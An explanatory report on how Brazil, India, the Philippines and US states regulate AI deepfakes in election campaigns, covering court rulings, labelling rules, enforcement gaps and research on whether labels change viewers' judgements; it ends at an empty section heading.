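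A complaint succeeded against the federal deputy Lindbergh Farias, an ally of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 13 June 2026, Farias posted an Instagram video of a football match that never took place. In it, lifelike versions of Lula and Farias played against political opponents including Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who was preparing to run for president. The caption said Lula was thrashing the Bolsonaros on public security and linked them to militias.

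Bolsonaro's Liberal Party complained to the TSE. It said the video had 30,600 views and 283 shares on a profile with about 727,000 followers. The party wanted the post removed and Farias barred from reposting it. It also asked for other platforms to be warned and for copies to be blocked automatically using a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognise the same file.

Justice André Mendonça granted only part of this. He gave Farias and Instagram 24 hours to remove the post and threatened Farias with a daily fine. He refused to order the automatic blocking and the general warnings, because they could have affected legitimate criticism or news reports about the dispute. The full court unanimously upheld his order on 14 August, in TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026).

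That was 62 days after Farias posted the video. The judgment does not say when the complaint was filed, when Mendonça issued his original order, or when Instagram complied, so the video may have been up for a few days or for most of those two months.

To protect political criticism, Mendonça wrote that satire, football metaphors and exaggeration did not justify removing content. He objected that the figures looked real and that he could see no clear notice that AI had made them. People often watch short videos quickly and without context, so even a playful one might confuse some of them. He allowed Farias to post the video again with a prominent label.

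Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but wanted a stricter rule. He argued that a missing label is unlawful in itself, and so is making someone appear to say what they never said, whether or not the video could deceive anyone. He also thought it did not matter whether the fake helped or harmed the person shown. He found that the football video broke the deepfake ban as well as the labelling rule, so on his reading a label might not have made it lawful.

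### The ruling of 1 September 2026

Two and a half weeks later, the court had to choose between these approaches in a case about Flávio Bolsonaro himself. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was in prison for leading a coup attempt. An AI-generated version of the father had appeared at the Liberal Party's July convention in São Paulo, urging the audience to welcome Flávio and support his candidacy. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 other cases, including some over simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls.

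The justices voted 4–3 not to punish the senator. According to AP (2026), the majority reasoned that the video was not a political advertisement for the public. The party had made it for a private event, before his candidacy was official. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) likewise reported that most justices did not consider the video electoral propaganda, and Article 9-C bans deepfakes only in propaganda.

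There is a good case for the opposite result. The video was a synthetic endorsement meant to help a candidacy, and under Article 9-C it would not matter whether Jair Bolsonaro had agreed to it. The 2024 resolution also extends Articles 9-B and 9-C to political content published outside the official campaign, so the July date does not decide the matter. The football video was even earlier, and the court had unanimously ordered its removal. The two cases differ mainly in their audience, since anyone could watch Farias's post, while the convention was a party event. That distinction is weak for a presidential convention, because supporters and journalists can film what happens on stage and post it within minutes.

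In a separate 5–2 vote, the court defined a deepfake. Correio do Povo's *TSE define três critérios para definir o que é deepfake ilícito* reported that most justices followed Nunes Marques. To count as a deepfake, content must be made or manipulated with AI or an equivalent technology, and it must create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictional person. It must also be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026).

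The argument for requiring realism is that the rules exist to prevent deception. Mendonça had said in August that they were meant to protect voters from fabricated content that looks real, and a crude cartoon poses no such threat. The argument against comes from Floriano's opinion in the same case. He thought voters should decide based on what politicians really said, and that inventing their words is a falsehood even when the invention is obvious. His rule would also be easier to apply, because nobody would have to judge how lifelike a video is. South Korean police had to make that judgement about the South Gyeongsang videos, and the deepfake case collapsed as a result.

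The consequences for campaign videos are as follows.

| AI-generated campaign video | Literal reading of Article 9-C | Definition of September 2026 | New post in the blackout window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, labelled, made with the candidate's consent | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Obvious cartoon of a candidate, labelled | Banned | Allowed, unless it spreads a falsehood | Banned |
| Obvious cartoon of a candidate, unlabelled | Banned | Unlawful because the label is missing | Banned |

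The September definition gave the blackout window a clearer purpose, because one type of video was now lawful on most days but unlawful just before the vote. The definition is harder to reconcile with the Farias order. Mendonça had found the football video realistic but still allowed Farias to repost it with a label. Under the definition, the video appears to be a deepfake, which is unlawful even with a label.

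It also came late, two and a half years after the ban and 33 days before the first round, with the campaign already under way. The court could have settled the question in March, when it was already rewriting the rules and no candidate's case depended on the answer.

### The October vote

The first round took place on 4 October, and the blackout began on 1 October. Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro went through to a runoff on 25 October, with a second blackout from 22 October.

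On 21 October, the day before that window opened, Nunes Marques suspended posts containing artificial content at the request of Lula's campaign. The campaign had complained about posts on 32 social media profiles, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The next day, Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reported that the court had a record 804 election cases of all kinds, and named deepfakes and the campaigns' use of WhatsApp channels among the difficulties.

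Nobody knows how many posts the blackout window stopped. A count of court cases would not show this, because it would leave out posts that platforms removed on their own and posts that nobody reported. Courts also have little time to act in the 72 hours before the vote. A 24-hour removal deadline, like the one Mendonça set in the Farias case, would take up a third of that time. If a video were posted on the Saturday evening before the vote, the deadline would pass after the polls had closed. The resolution therefore depends heavily on platforms, which must remove such content immediately even without a court order.

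It is also unclear whether anyone has lost a candidacy or a seat under Article 9-C. In July 2026 a TSE justice promised that politicians who abused AI would lose their mandates. But Farias received a removal order and the threat of a daily fine, and Flávio Bolsonaro stayed in the race without any penalty for the convention video.

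## Do labelling rules get followed, and do labels work?

Under a labelling rule, Bruno Reis could clearly have posted the clips of himself dancing in Salvador legally, as long as he said they were made with AI. Officials enforcing such a rule don't have to decide how realistic a fake is. But labels protect voters only if campaigns add them and people who see them judge the material differently.

India has more voters than any other country that has tried labelling rules, and its parties use AI heavily and openly. During the 2025 campaign in the state of Bihar, a member of the Rashtriya Janata Dal's social media team told the fact-checking site BOOM that the party was the first there to use AI in its songs and videos. The team joined AI clips of seven or eight seconds into longer reels. The Congress party, India's main national opposition, put an AI-made monkey in its satirical videos. A total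 ban would have prohibited all of this, but the Election Commission of India (ECI) has never proposed one.

### Three advisories

In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked India's parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) reports that no party did. The Election Commission of India (ECI) issued its first advisory on synthetic media that May, partway through a general election, after the Delhi High Court asked it to consider a petition about deepfakes. It told parties to keep their accounts free of videos that broke existing law or the Model Code of Conduct, the ECI's rules for campaigns. Parties had to remove any such video within three hours of receiving notice of it, and identify and warn whoever was responsible. Waghre notes that the ECI did not explain what counted as notice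 or how it would be given.

The advisory's first serious test came that November in Maharashtra. Between 10:58 and 11:04 pm on the night before the vote, the official account of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, posted what it called leaked recordings that implicated several people, including a member of a rival party, in a scam. Analyses by two fact-checking organisations suggest that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the ECI had acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026, 14 months later.

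The ECI first asked for labels in a January 2025 advisory, before the Delhi state election. Deccan Herald reported that the advisory also required disclaimers in advertisements that used synthetic content. In September the ECI made labels compulsory for the coming Bihar election and told officers in all 243 constituencies to watch for unlabelled material, according to Patna Press' *India’s Election Commission Mandates Labels on AI-Generated Election Videos and Images* (2025).

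The third advisory followed on 24 October 2025, shortly before Bihar voted. Business Today (2025) reports that it applies to every election until further orders, and that the ECI based it on Article 324 of the constitution, which gives the commission control over elections. The label must read "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". It must cover at least 10% of the visible display area, or the first 10% of an audio clip, according to Deccan Herald. A full-width strip would take up a tenth of the height of an upright phone screen, and a 30-second voice message would need three seconds of disclosure.

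Parties also have to name the maker of AI campaign material in the caption or the metadata. They may not use anyone's voice or likeness without consent, and the three-hour removal deadline still applies. They must keep records of all their AI campaign material, including who made each item and when, so that the ECI can check them later.

Those records could make the rule much easier to enforce, because an official could compare a party's list with its Instagram page and find the unlabelled videos without detection software. This would work only for material the party admitted making, and only if the ECI asked for the lists. Neither Waghre nor the press audits of the 2026 elections mention the ECI doing so.

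### The national IT rules

In February 2026, India's information technology ministry put a similar duty on platforms. It announced amendments to the national IT rules on 10 February that took effect ten days later, according to SCC Online (2026). They cover AI-made or AI-altered sound, images and video, whether or not the material relates to an election. Users must declare AI material when they upload it, and large platforms must verify the declaration. Platforms must then add a label and permanent metadata, a form of provenance data. DW reported that nobody may suppress or remove the label.

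The ministry also cut the deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three, counted from a court order or official notice, not from the upload. For certain complaints the limit is two hours, and a platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts, according to Bar and Bench. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* quotes the lawyer Akash Karmakar, who told Reuters that removal within three hours was "practically impossible".

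The ministry's October 2025 draft contained the same 10% standard that the ECI adopted for parties two days later. The final rules required only "prominent visibility in the visual display", which left platforms without the measurable size standard that parties had. They also didn't specify how long the label had to stay on screen, so a one-second notice in a minute-long video might have counted as prominent. In April 2026 the ministry proposed requiring labels to be continuously visible, ThePrint reported. It then extended the consultation to 7 May, by which time the spring's state elections were over.

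### What Indian parties posted

Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry voted that spring, with both sets of rules in force. The Quint's fact-checkers searched for AI-generated videos relating to four of these elections and found about 19 from January to April. Neither the people who posted the videos nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Several came from official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK, the party then governing Tamil Nadu.

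None of the 19 examples was labelled, but this doesn't give a compliance rate, because the fact-checkers searched for examples by keyword and may have ignored properly labelled videos. Their list does show that parties left labels off even when they had little to hide. The BJP's Assam branch used an unlabelled AI video to celebrate the recognition of an old royal burial site as a UNESCO World Heritage Site, and Congress and the DMK used unlabelled AI videos to present their manifestos. The Quint found no apparent misinformation in the manifesto videos, but leaving off the labels still broke the ECI's rule.

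A label would hardly have helped with two other, much uglier videos, since people objected to their message and not to any uncertainty about whether the events had happened. In February the BJP's Assam branch posted a video in which the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shot at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. It disappeared after a public outcry. The previous autumn, the branch had deleted an AI video after complaints to the police, by which time it had about 5 million views, according to Alt News.

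The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, an advocacy group based in the Netherlands, did a larger study of Assam. It examined more than 2,400 posts from November 2025 to early April 2026 and judged at least 432 of them, with more than 45 million views in total, likely to be AI-generated, BOOM reported. BOOM says most of these carried no disclosure, but the only figures it gives for unlabelled posts, 64 on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, add up to 40% of the 432. Another 31 deepfake videos of the Congress leader Gaurav Gogoi stayed up without a warning.

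A single Instagram account, Politooons, accounted for 88% of the views. The group thinks it is a coordinated operation that promotes the BJP's themes, but many accounts in the network the group describes don't disclose who owns them. The ECI's advisories address parties, candidates and their representatives, so the ECI has little power over an anonymous account unless someone can link it to a campaign. Otherwise, the IT rules make the user and the platform responsible for ensuring the content is labelled. Even if every official party account in Assam had complied fully, most of the AI content people watched might not have changed.

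The group also counted 119 alleged violations of the ECI's rules, 15 of them linked to Sarma's personal account. None led to a public takedown, warning or penalty, and all the posts were still accessible weeks later. An advocacy group may define violations more broadly than the ECI does, and the ECI could have sent private notices. But The Quint, which is unconnected to the study, did not report any action against the parties in its own sample either.

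The Election Commission of India (ECI) did act against a lot of other material. Its press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), repeats the labelling duty and the three-hour deadline, and reports that officials had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 posts since 15 March, about 310 a day. These included posts that broke the code of conduct, threatened public order or spread false stories about the voting process. The action could be a removal, a police case or just a published rebuttal. The note does not break down the total, so it is unclear how many of the posts were AI fakes or lacked a required label.

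The ECI can also handle complaints quickly. By the same date, its cVIGIL app had received 323,099 complaints about code violations, and officials had resolved 96% of them within 100 minutes. A complaint about an unlabelled video on a party's own account should be one of the easier ones to check, so the shortage of visible action probably reflects priorities more than capacity. Waghre links the ECI's silence to wider allegations that it favours the BJP, but opposition parties also seem to have escaped any penalty for leaving out labels.

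Police have been more willing to act over what a video shows. In January 2025, Delhi police opened a case against the opposition Aam Aadmi Party over AI videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his home minister. In March 2026, Kerala police opened a case against the platform X and a user over a video of Modi and the ECI, according to the OECD's *Kerala Police Investigate AI-Generated Defamatory Video Targeting PM and Election Commission* (2026). The complaint in both cases was that the videos were objectionable or defamatory.

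### The Philippine disclosure rule

The Philippine election commission, COMELEC (2024), tried to find out in advance who was campaigning online. Its Resolution 11064, for the May 2025 midterm elections, required candidates and parties to register their official social media accounts and websites by 13 December 2024. NDV Law's *COMELEC Social Media Rules* lists the paperwork, which included a copy of an identity document and a notarised promise not to use the account for disinformation. The resolution also required a disclosure on all campaign material that used AI.

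The original resolution also required anyone else who ran an account to campaign for a candidate to register. COMELEC dropped this requirement for private individuals after people raised concerns about freedom of expression in consultations, as PTV News' *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts* reported. Ordinary supporters would therefore not have to see a notary before posting about an election. A Philippine equivalent of Politooons would also stay off the register if its owner claimed to be a private citizen.

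COMELEC does not appear to have published a count of how many candidates registered or how much AI material carried the disclosure. COMELEC and two other government agencies used a commercial "social listening" service to spot viral misinformation and threats to the election, according to a country profile by Arizona State University. Such a service can show that a video is spreading, but not that its maker used AI without disclosing it.

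If a platform refused to take a post down, COMELEC's task force could refer a complaint to other agencies. *Philippines Introduces New Guidelines on AI and Social Media Use*, a summary by the AI auditing company BABL AI, calls enforcement uneven and mentions several formal complaints, mostly against local candidates accused of using bot networks or fake accounts. Those offences are different from leaving out an AI disclosure and probably easier to notice.

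The fines in Andong, South Korea, show that an authority can punish a missing label if it wants to, but that case involved a single song. Authorities in India and the Philippines had far more material to check and seem to have focused on other violations.

### What a label changes

Even perfect compliance would achieve little if viewers ignored the labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a 2025 study of AI labels on images, reviews earlier experiments, including one in which Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. All ten made people more inclined to think that AI had generated or edited the content. People's trust in the label varied with its design, but none of the designs changed how much people engaged with the posts. If the same holds in a campaign, a labelled video could spread just as widely as an unlabelled one.

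People can believe that AI made a picture and still believe its message. Another experiment in the review found that labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated images, but its participants saw only images that were both AI-made and misleading. People who distrusted everything with a label would have done well in that test, but they would also have rejected the BJP's video about the burial site, which made a true claim. A further experiment found that labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the content was, or on whether they meant to share it.

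The clearest evidence on political persuasion comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Participants read messages arguing for various policies. Some saw the message labelled as written by AI, some saw it labelled as written by a human, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the others weren't sure.

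Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. This remained true when the researchers analysed only the 1,515 participants whom the labelling had influenced, which rules out the explanation that people had missed or doubted the label.

The researchers also checked whether party, education, age, prior knowledge or experience with AI tools changed the result. Only age seemed to matter, with older people reacting more negatively to an AI label than to a human one. The estimated effect was −3.13 (confidence interval −5.80 to −0.46), so the true effect could be close to zero. It was barely statistically significant after a correction for testing five characteristics (p = 0.044).

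The experiment tested written policy arguments, which can be just as good when AI writes them. A fake video, by contrast, works as evidence. Someone who sees Gogoi singing Pakistan's national anthem may believe that he really did, and a label the viewer trusts should correct that belief. But it may not remove the suspicion that he is the sort of person who would sing it. The policy messages could keep their effect after readers knew AI had written them, and a video's insinuation might well do the same.

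The label "AI-Generated" also describes how a video was made, but voters mainly need to know whether its content is true. Under the ECI's rule, the fake anthem and the real heritage site must carry the same label. A fact-check can tell them apart, but it takes hours or days, while a campaign can add a label before posting. Labels are therefore most useful against material that misleads people only because they think a camera recorded it.

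### Why an honest campaign might leave the label off

How much a label hurts a campaign depends partly on its wording. The same 2025 review reports that Epstein and colleagues tested several terms and found that people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI-made content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone was trying to mislead them. The ECI's three permitted phrases avoid both words, while Brazil's Article 9-B requires a campaign to state that its content is fabricated or manipulated. A candidate in Brazil who uses AI to illustrate a promised bridge must therefore use a label that many viewers will read as an admission of deceit.

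Neutrally worded labels may also reduce trust. In one of the reviewed experiments, people found news less trustworthy when it had an AI label. The labels in the persuasion experiment did not weaken the messages, but that experiment measured opinions about policies, and a candidate would also worry about looking cheap or dishonest. A party that expects to lose even a little trust has a reason to leave the label off if its rivals are doing so.

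The risk of punishment would have to outweigh that loss, and in India the risk looks tiny. If each of the 119 alleged violations in Assam had carried an independent 2.5% chance of a public penalty, the probability of seeing no penalties would have been about 5%, so the real chance of a penalty was probably lower than 2.5%. Even at that rate, a fine as large as the one in Andong, about $3,400, would cost a party an average of $85 per post. This calculation is rough, because the violations weren't all about labels and officials who ignored one may have been more likely to ignore the next. But a party would hardly notice $85 in the budget of a state campaign, and it might well pay that to keep a tenth of the screen free.

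Partial compliance can also make the remaining unlabelled fakes more believable. Suppose that 100 authentic videos and 100 realistic AI videos circulate during a campaign. If nobody uses labels, half of the unlabelled videos are authentic. If honest campaigns label 90 of the AI videos, 100 of the 110 unlabelled videos (91%) are authentic. A viewer who has learned to look for labels then has good reason to trust an unlabelled video, including the ten fakes that break the rule. Those ten are also likely to be among the most deceptive, because people who want to fool voters have the strongest reason not to label.

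Labels are too rare in Indian campaigns for this to matter much yet. It could matter more if the 2026 IT rules start to work on the big platforms while material on WhatsApp stays unlabelled. In *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026), Indian officials expected hostile groups to produce 100 to 150 political deepfakes a day before the seven state elections of 2027, compared with five to ten in normal times. These groups would not label their videos voluntarily, and the officials were especially worried about WhatsApp forwards in rural areas.

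Official party accounts are much easier to monitor. The ECI knows who runs them, the posts are public, and the parties are supposed to have a list of everything they made with AI. If the ECI checked a few dozen posts a week against those lists and published the results, leaving off a label would start to have consequences for parties, and honest campaigns would have less reason to fear being the only ones complying.

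## How have US state laws fared in court and in campaigns?

Most US states that regulate election deepfakes require labels, as India does. But the United States has no equivalent of the ECI or Brazil's TSE. States run elections under their own laws, Congress has passed no law on AI in campaign advertising, and the federal agency that oversees campaign finance declined to write a rule. A candidate who objects to a fake has to persuade a state official, a prosecutor or a judge to apply a state law. The person who made the fake can then ask a federal court to strike that law down.

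About 31 states regulate political deepfakes and at least 28 require disclosure, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 states, but notes that courts have delayed some of these laws.

State laws differ in when they apply, what they ban and who enforces them. Colorado's applies for 90 days before a general election, Montana's for 60 and Texas's for 30. In most states a label makes a deepfake lawful, but Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, labelled or not, if the person spreading them intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Prosecutors enforce the laws in Texas and Minnesota. In Colorado and Montana, complaints go first to a state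 office that handles campaign rules.

### The federal commission and the Biden robocall

In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to write a rule applying an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. The ban forbids a federal candidate from damaging an opponent by pretending to speak on that opponent's behalf. In September 2024 the commissioners decided not to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation confirming that the ban applies whatever technology a candidate uses. Sean Cooksey, the FEC's chairman at the time, had argued that the agency should wait for Congress and study how campaigns were using AI.

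The interpretation probably doesn't cover most AI attack ads. An ad that names its sponsor and shows a fake opponent saying something outrageous may deceive people about what the opponent said, but it doesn't hide who is behind the ad. The FEC also lost its quorum in spring 2025 and didn't regain it that year, so it could not have opened a case over even a clear violation.

In the best-known American case, thousands of voters got phone calls two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. An imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the recording. He had paid a magician $150 for it.

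The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million that September for disguising where the calls came from. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle its own case.

State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the vote was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, was not a candidate in it. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so it is not known which argument persuaded the jurors.

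Prosecutors had much more evidence here than South Korean officials had about the picture of the man in the market. They knew Kramer was responsible, and he had admitted it. Even so, the only penalties were for breaking telephone rules, which would not have applied if he had posted the same recording on social media.

### California's ban on deceptive election content

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a mock campaign ad on YouTube in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris said things she had never said. He labelled it a parody. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recounts that Elon Musk then shared it on X without mentioning that it was a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom singled the video out as illegal under a new Californian law, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case page by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. Kohls sued California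 and later Minnesota, so the same video tested both states' laws.

California's law, AB 2839, covered digital content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic recording. It banned such content if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Candidates could post fakes of themselves and satirists could post parodies, but both had to label them. Anyone who received a banned item could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

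In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked the California law. One problem was that the law required parodies to carry a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. A label that size would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Mendez struck down the whole law in August 2025.

He applied strict scrutiny, a test that American courts use when a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, and that few laws pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive measure would work. The test applied to AB 2839 partly because the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. It also let candidates and broadcasters post labelled fakes that other people could not post at all.

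California first defended AB 2839 by comparing it to restrictions that courts already accept, such as those on defamation and fraud. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or was injured by it, while AB 2839 required only that harm was reasonably likely. Defamation suits are brought by the person whose reputation suffered, but under AB 2839 a candidate's supporters could each have sued a satirist over the same joke.

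California did better at showing it had a compelling reason for the law. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and even keep them from voting, and he mentioned the Biden robocall among the state's evidence. The law failed because he thought the state had other options. Public figures could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. California could limit the law to demonstrably false claims about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates who had been harmed sue. It could also pay for public education, or leave the matter to fact-checkers.

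California's best argument came from its expert, who said that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to counteract. Mendez pointed to the challengers' evidence that X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok were already working at scale. This seems a weak answer to a fake released the night before a vote, since many people will have watched it before a note appears, and a defamation suit would take far longer. His objection to letting almost anyone sue is much stronger.

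The narrower law he described might well have covered the Biden robocall, a lie meant to keep people from voting, but it would not cover a video of a candidate insulting farmers. Most of the AI ads in the 2026 campaign were more like the video than the robocall.

### Section 230 and the duties of platforms

A companion law, AB 2655, would have required large social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates close to an election after users reported them. X, the video site Rumble, Kohls and the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law, and Mendez struck it down in August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. The challengers argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but Mendez based his decision on Section 230 and did not decide the First Amendment question.

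Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. Someone defamed by a post can sue its author, but usually not the site that hosted it. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so a state can't make a platform liable for leaving a user's deepfake up.

The case for AB 2655 was practical. Only the platform can stop a video within hours, and the law would have required it to act only after a report. Brazil made platforms jointly liable in its 2026 rules for the same reason. Section 230 in its present form prevents American states from copying that approach, however carefully they word their laws, but Congress could adopt it.

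X also sued Minnesota, whose law does not require platforms to remove content. X said the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicted with Section 230. In July 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold until an appeals court decided Kohls's case, but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

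That December she ruled that X lacked standing to bring the claim. To have standing, a challenger must show that the law threatens it. The Minnesota law applies to people who spread a deepfake intending to hurt a candidate or sway an election, and X's lawyer conceded that X had no such intention. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her remark that X was "agnostic about a user's motivation". The ruling still suits X, because if a platform that is indifferent to its users' motives can't break the law, Minnesota can charge a user over a deepfake but can do little to get the platform to take it down.

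### Minnesota and the parody label

Kohls's case against Minnesota went quite differently from the one in California. He sued with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video without mentioning that it was a parody. They argued that the law violated the First Amendment and was too vague, and asked the court to block its enforcement while the case was pending.

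The district court refused in January 2025 to block the law during the lawsuit, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld that decision on 9 February 2026. It held that Kohls lacked standing because the law covers only videos so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and he had labelled his as a parody. Franson had standing, but she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking the court to block it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges thought the delay showed that the matter was not urgent.

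Neither reason concerns whether the ban is constitutional. Minnesota can enforce it for now but has not yet had to defend it under strict scrutiny in the appeals court.

In a petition for the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the ban depends only on how realistic a video is and makes no exception for an accompanying title. The word "parody" appeared only in the title of Kohls's video. The objection has some force, because anyone who saw the video through Musk's post saw the same images and heard the same voice without seeing the title. Under the court's reasoning, Franson may have committed a crime by posting the same video that Kohls had posted lawfully.

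Minnesota's law is narrower than California's because it requires intent, though perhaps not by much, since nearly everyone who posts a political video during a campaign hopes to influence the result.

### Labelling laws in Hawaii and Montana

In 2026, two federal judges rejected the best argument states have for their labelling laws, which is that these laws should survive more easily than bans because a label leaves the video up. Janet Ellis, the Democratic state senator who sponsored Montana's law, made this argument in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*, saying, "It just requires disclosure."

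Hawaii's Act 191 banned deceptive AI content about candidates from February to November of election years unless it carried a prominent disclaimer. Violators risked fines and jail. The Babylon Bee sued, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January (The Washington Times, 2026). She found that the state had not shown that teaching voters digital and political literacy would work less well than the ban. She also worried that the law let officials judge how risky content was, which would let them target views they disliked.

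A state would probably struggle to meet that burden, because it would have to prove that an education campaign nobody has run would fail. The experiments in which labels did not make messages less persuasive do not help the state, which has to show that the labels it requires achieve something.

Montana's 2025 law requires a disclaimer on AI content that depicts a candidate or party in the 60 days before an election, if the aim is to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, ran a political committee that sent mailers attacking state legislators. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), one set showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins, and another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump. Three candidates complained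 to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, and Bartel sued.

Just before the court hearing on 21 August, the commissioner concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* suggests that the state was trying to avoid a ruling on the law itself. This is an opponent's interpretation, though the complaints had been pending for months.

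In September, Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's law probably violated the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. The order covers only them, so Montana could still enforce the law against every other campaign in the November election.

| Law | Main requirement | Result in court |
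|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No deceptive fakes likely to harm a candidate | Struck down, August 2025 (First Amendment; too vague) |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms must remove reported deepfakes | Struck down, August 2025 (Section 230) |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | No realistic deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or sway a vote | Still enforceable; no ruling on its constitutionality |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Disclaimer, February to November of election years | Struck down, January 2026 (First and Fourteenth Amendments) |
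| Montana SB 25 | Disclaimer, 60 days before an election | Blocked for one committee, September 2026 |

### AI attack ads in 2025 and 2026

Party organisations were using realistic fakes openly by the autumn of 2025. That October the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate. In the video, the fake Schumer says of the government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to a news site, but not on camera. The video had a small AI label in a corner.

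A month later the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, went further. It released a video in which his opponent, Jon Ossoff, mocked farmers and defended the shutdown, though Ossoff had said none of it. Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, reports that the video carried a small disclaimer and that the campaign planned to make more such videos.

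By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads in the midterm campaigns, on which $137 million had been spent. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026), which reported these figures, described Republicans and their allies as flooding the midterms with such ads. The spending works out at about $620,000 per ad.

Some of the ads were cartoonish, and their makers called them parody. Others were hard to tell from real footage. Walker reported that Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an ad that mixed real and inaccurate statements by his opponent, James Talarico. An ad in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary showed one of the candidates busing undocumented immigrants to polling places.

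There seems to be no published figure for how many of the 220 carried a label. In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that some campaigns omitted disclosures despite state laws. Labels may not have protected the targets much anyway. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that such ads can work even when viewers know they are fake.

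### What happened to the complaints

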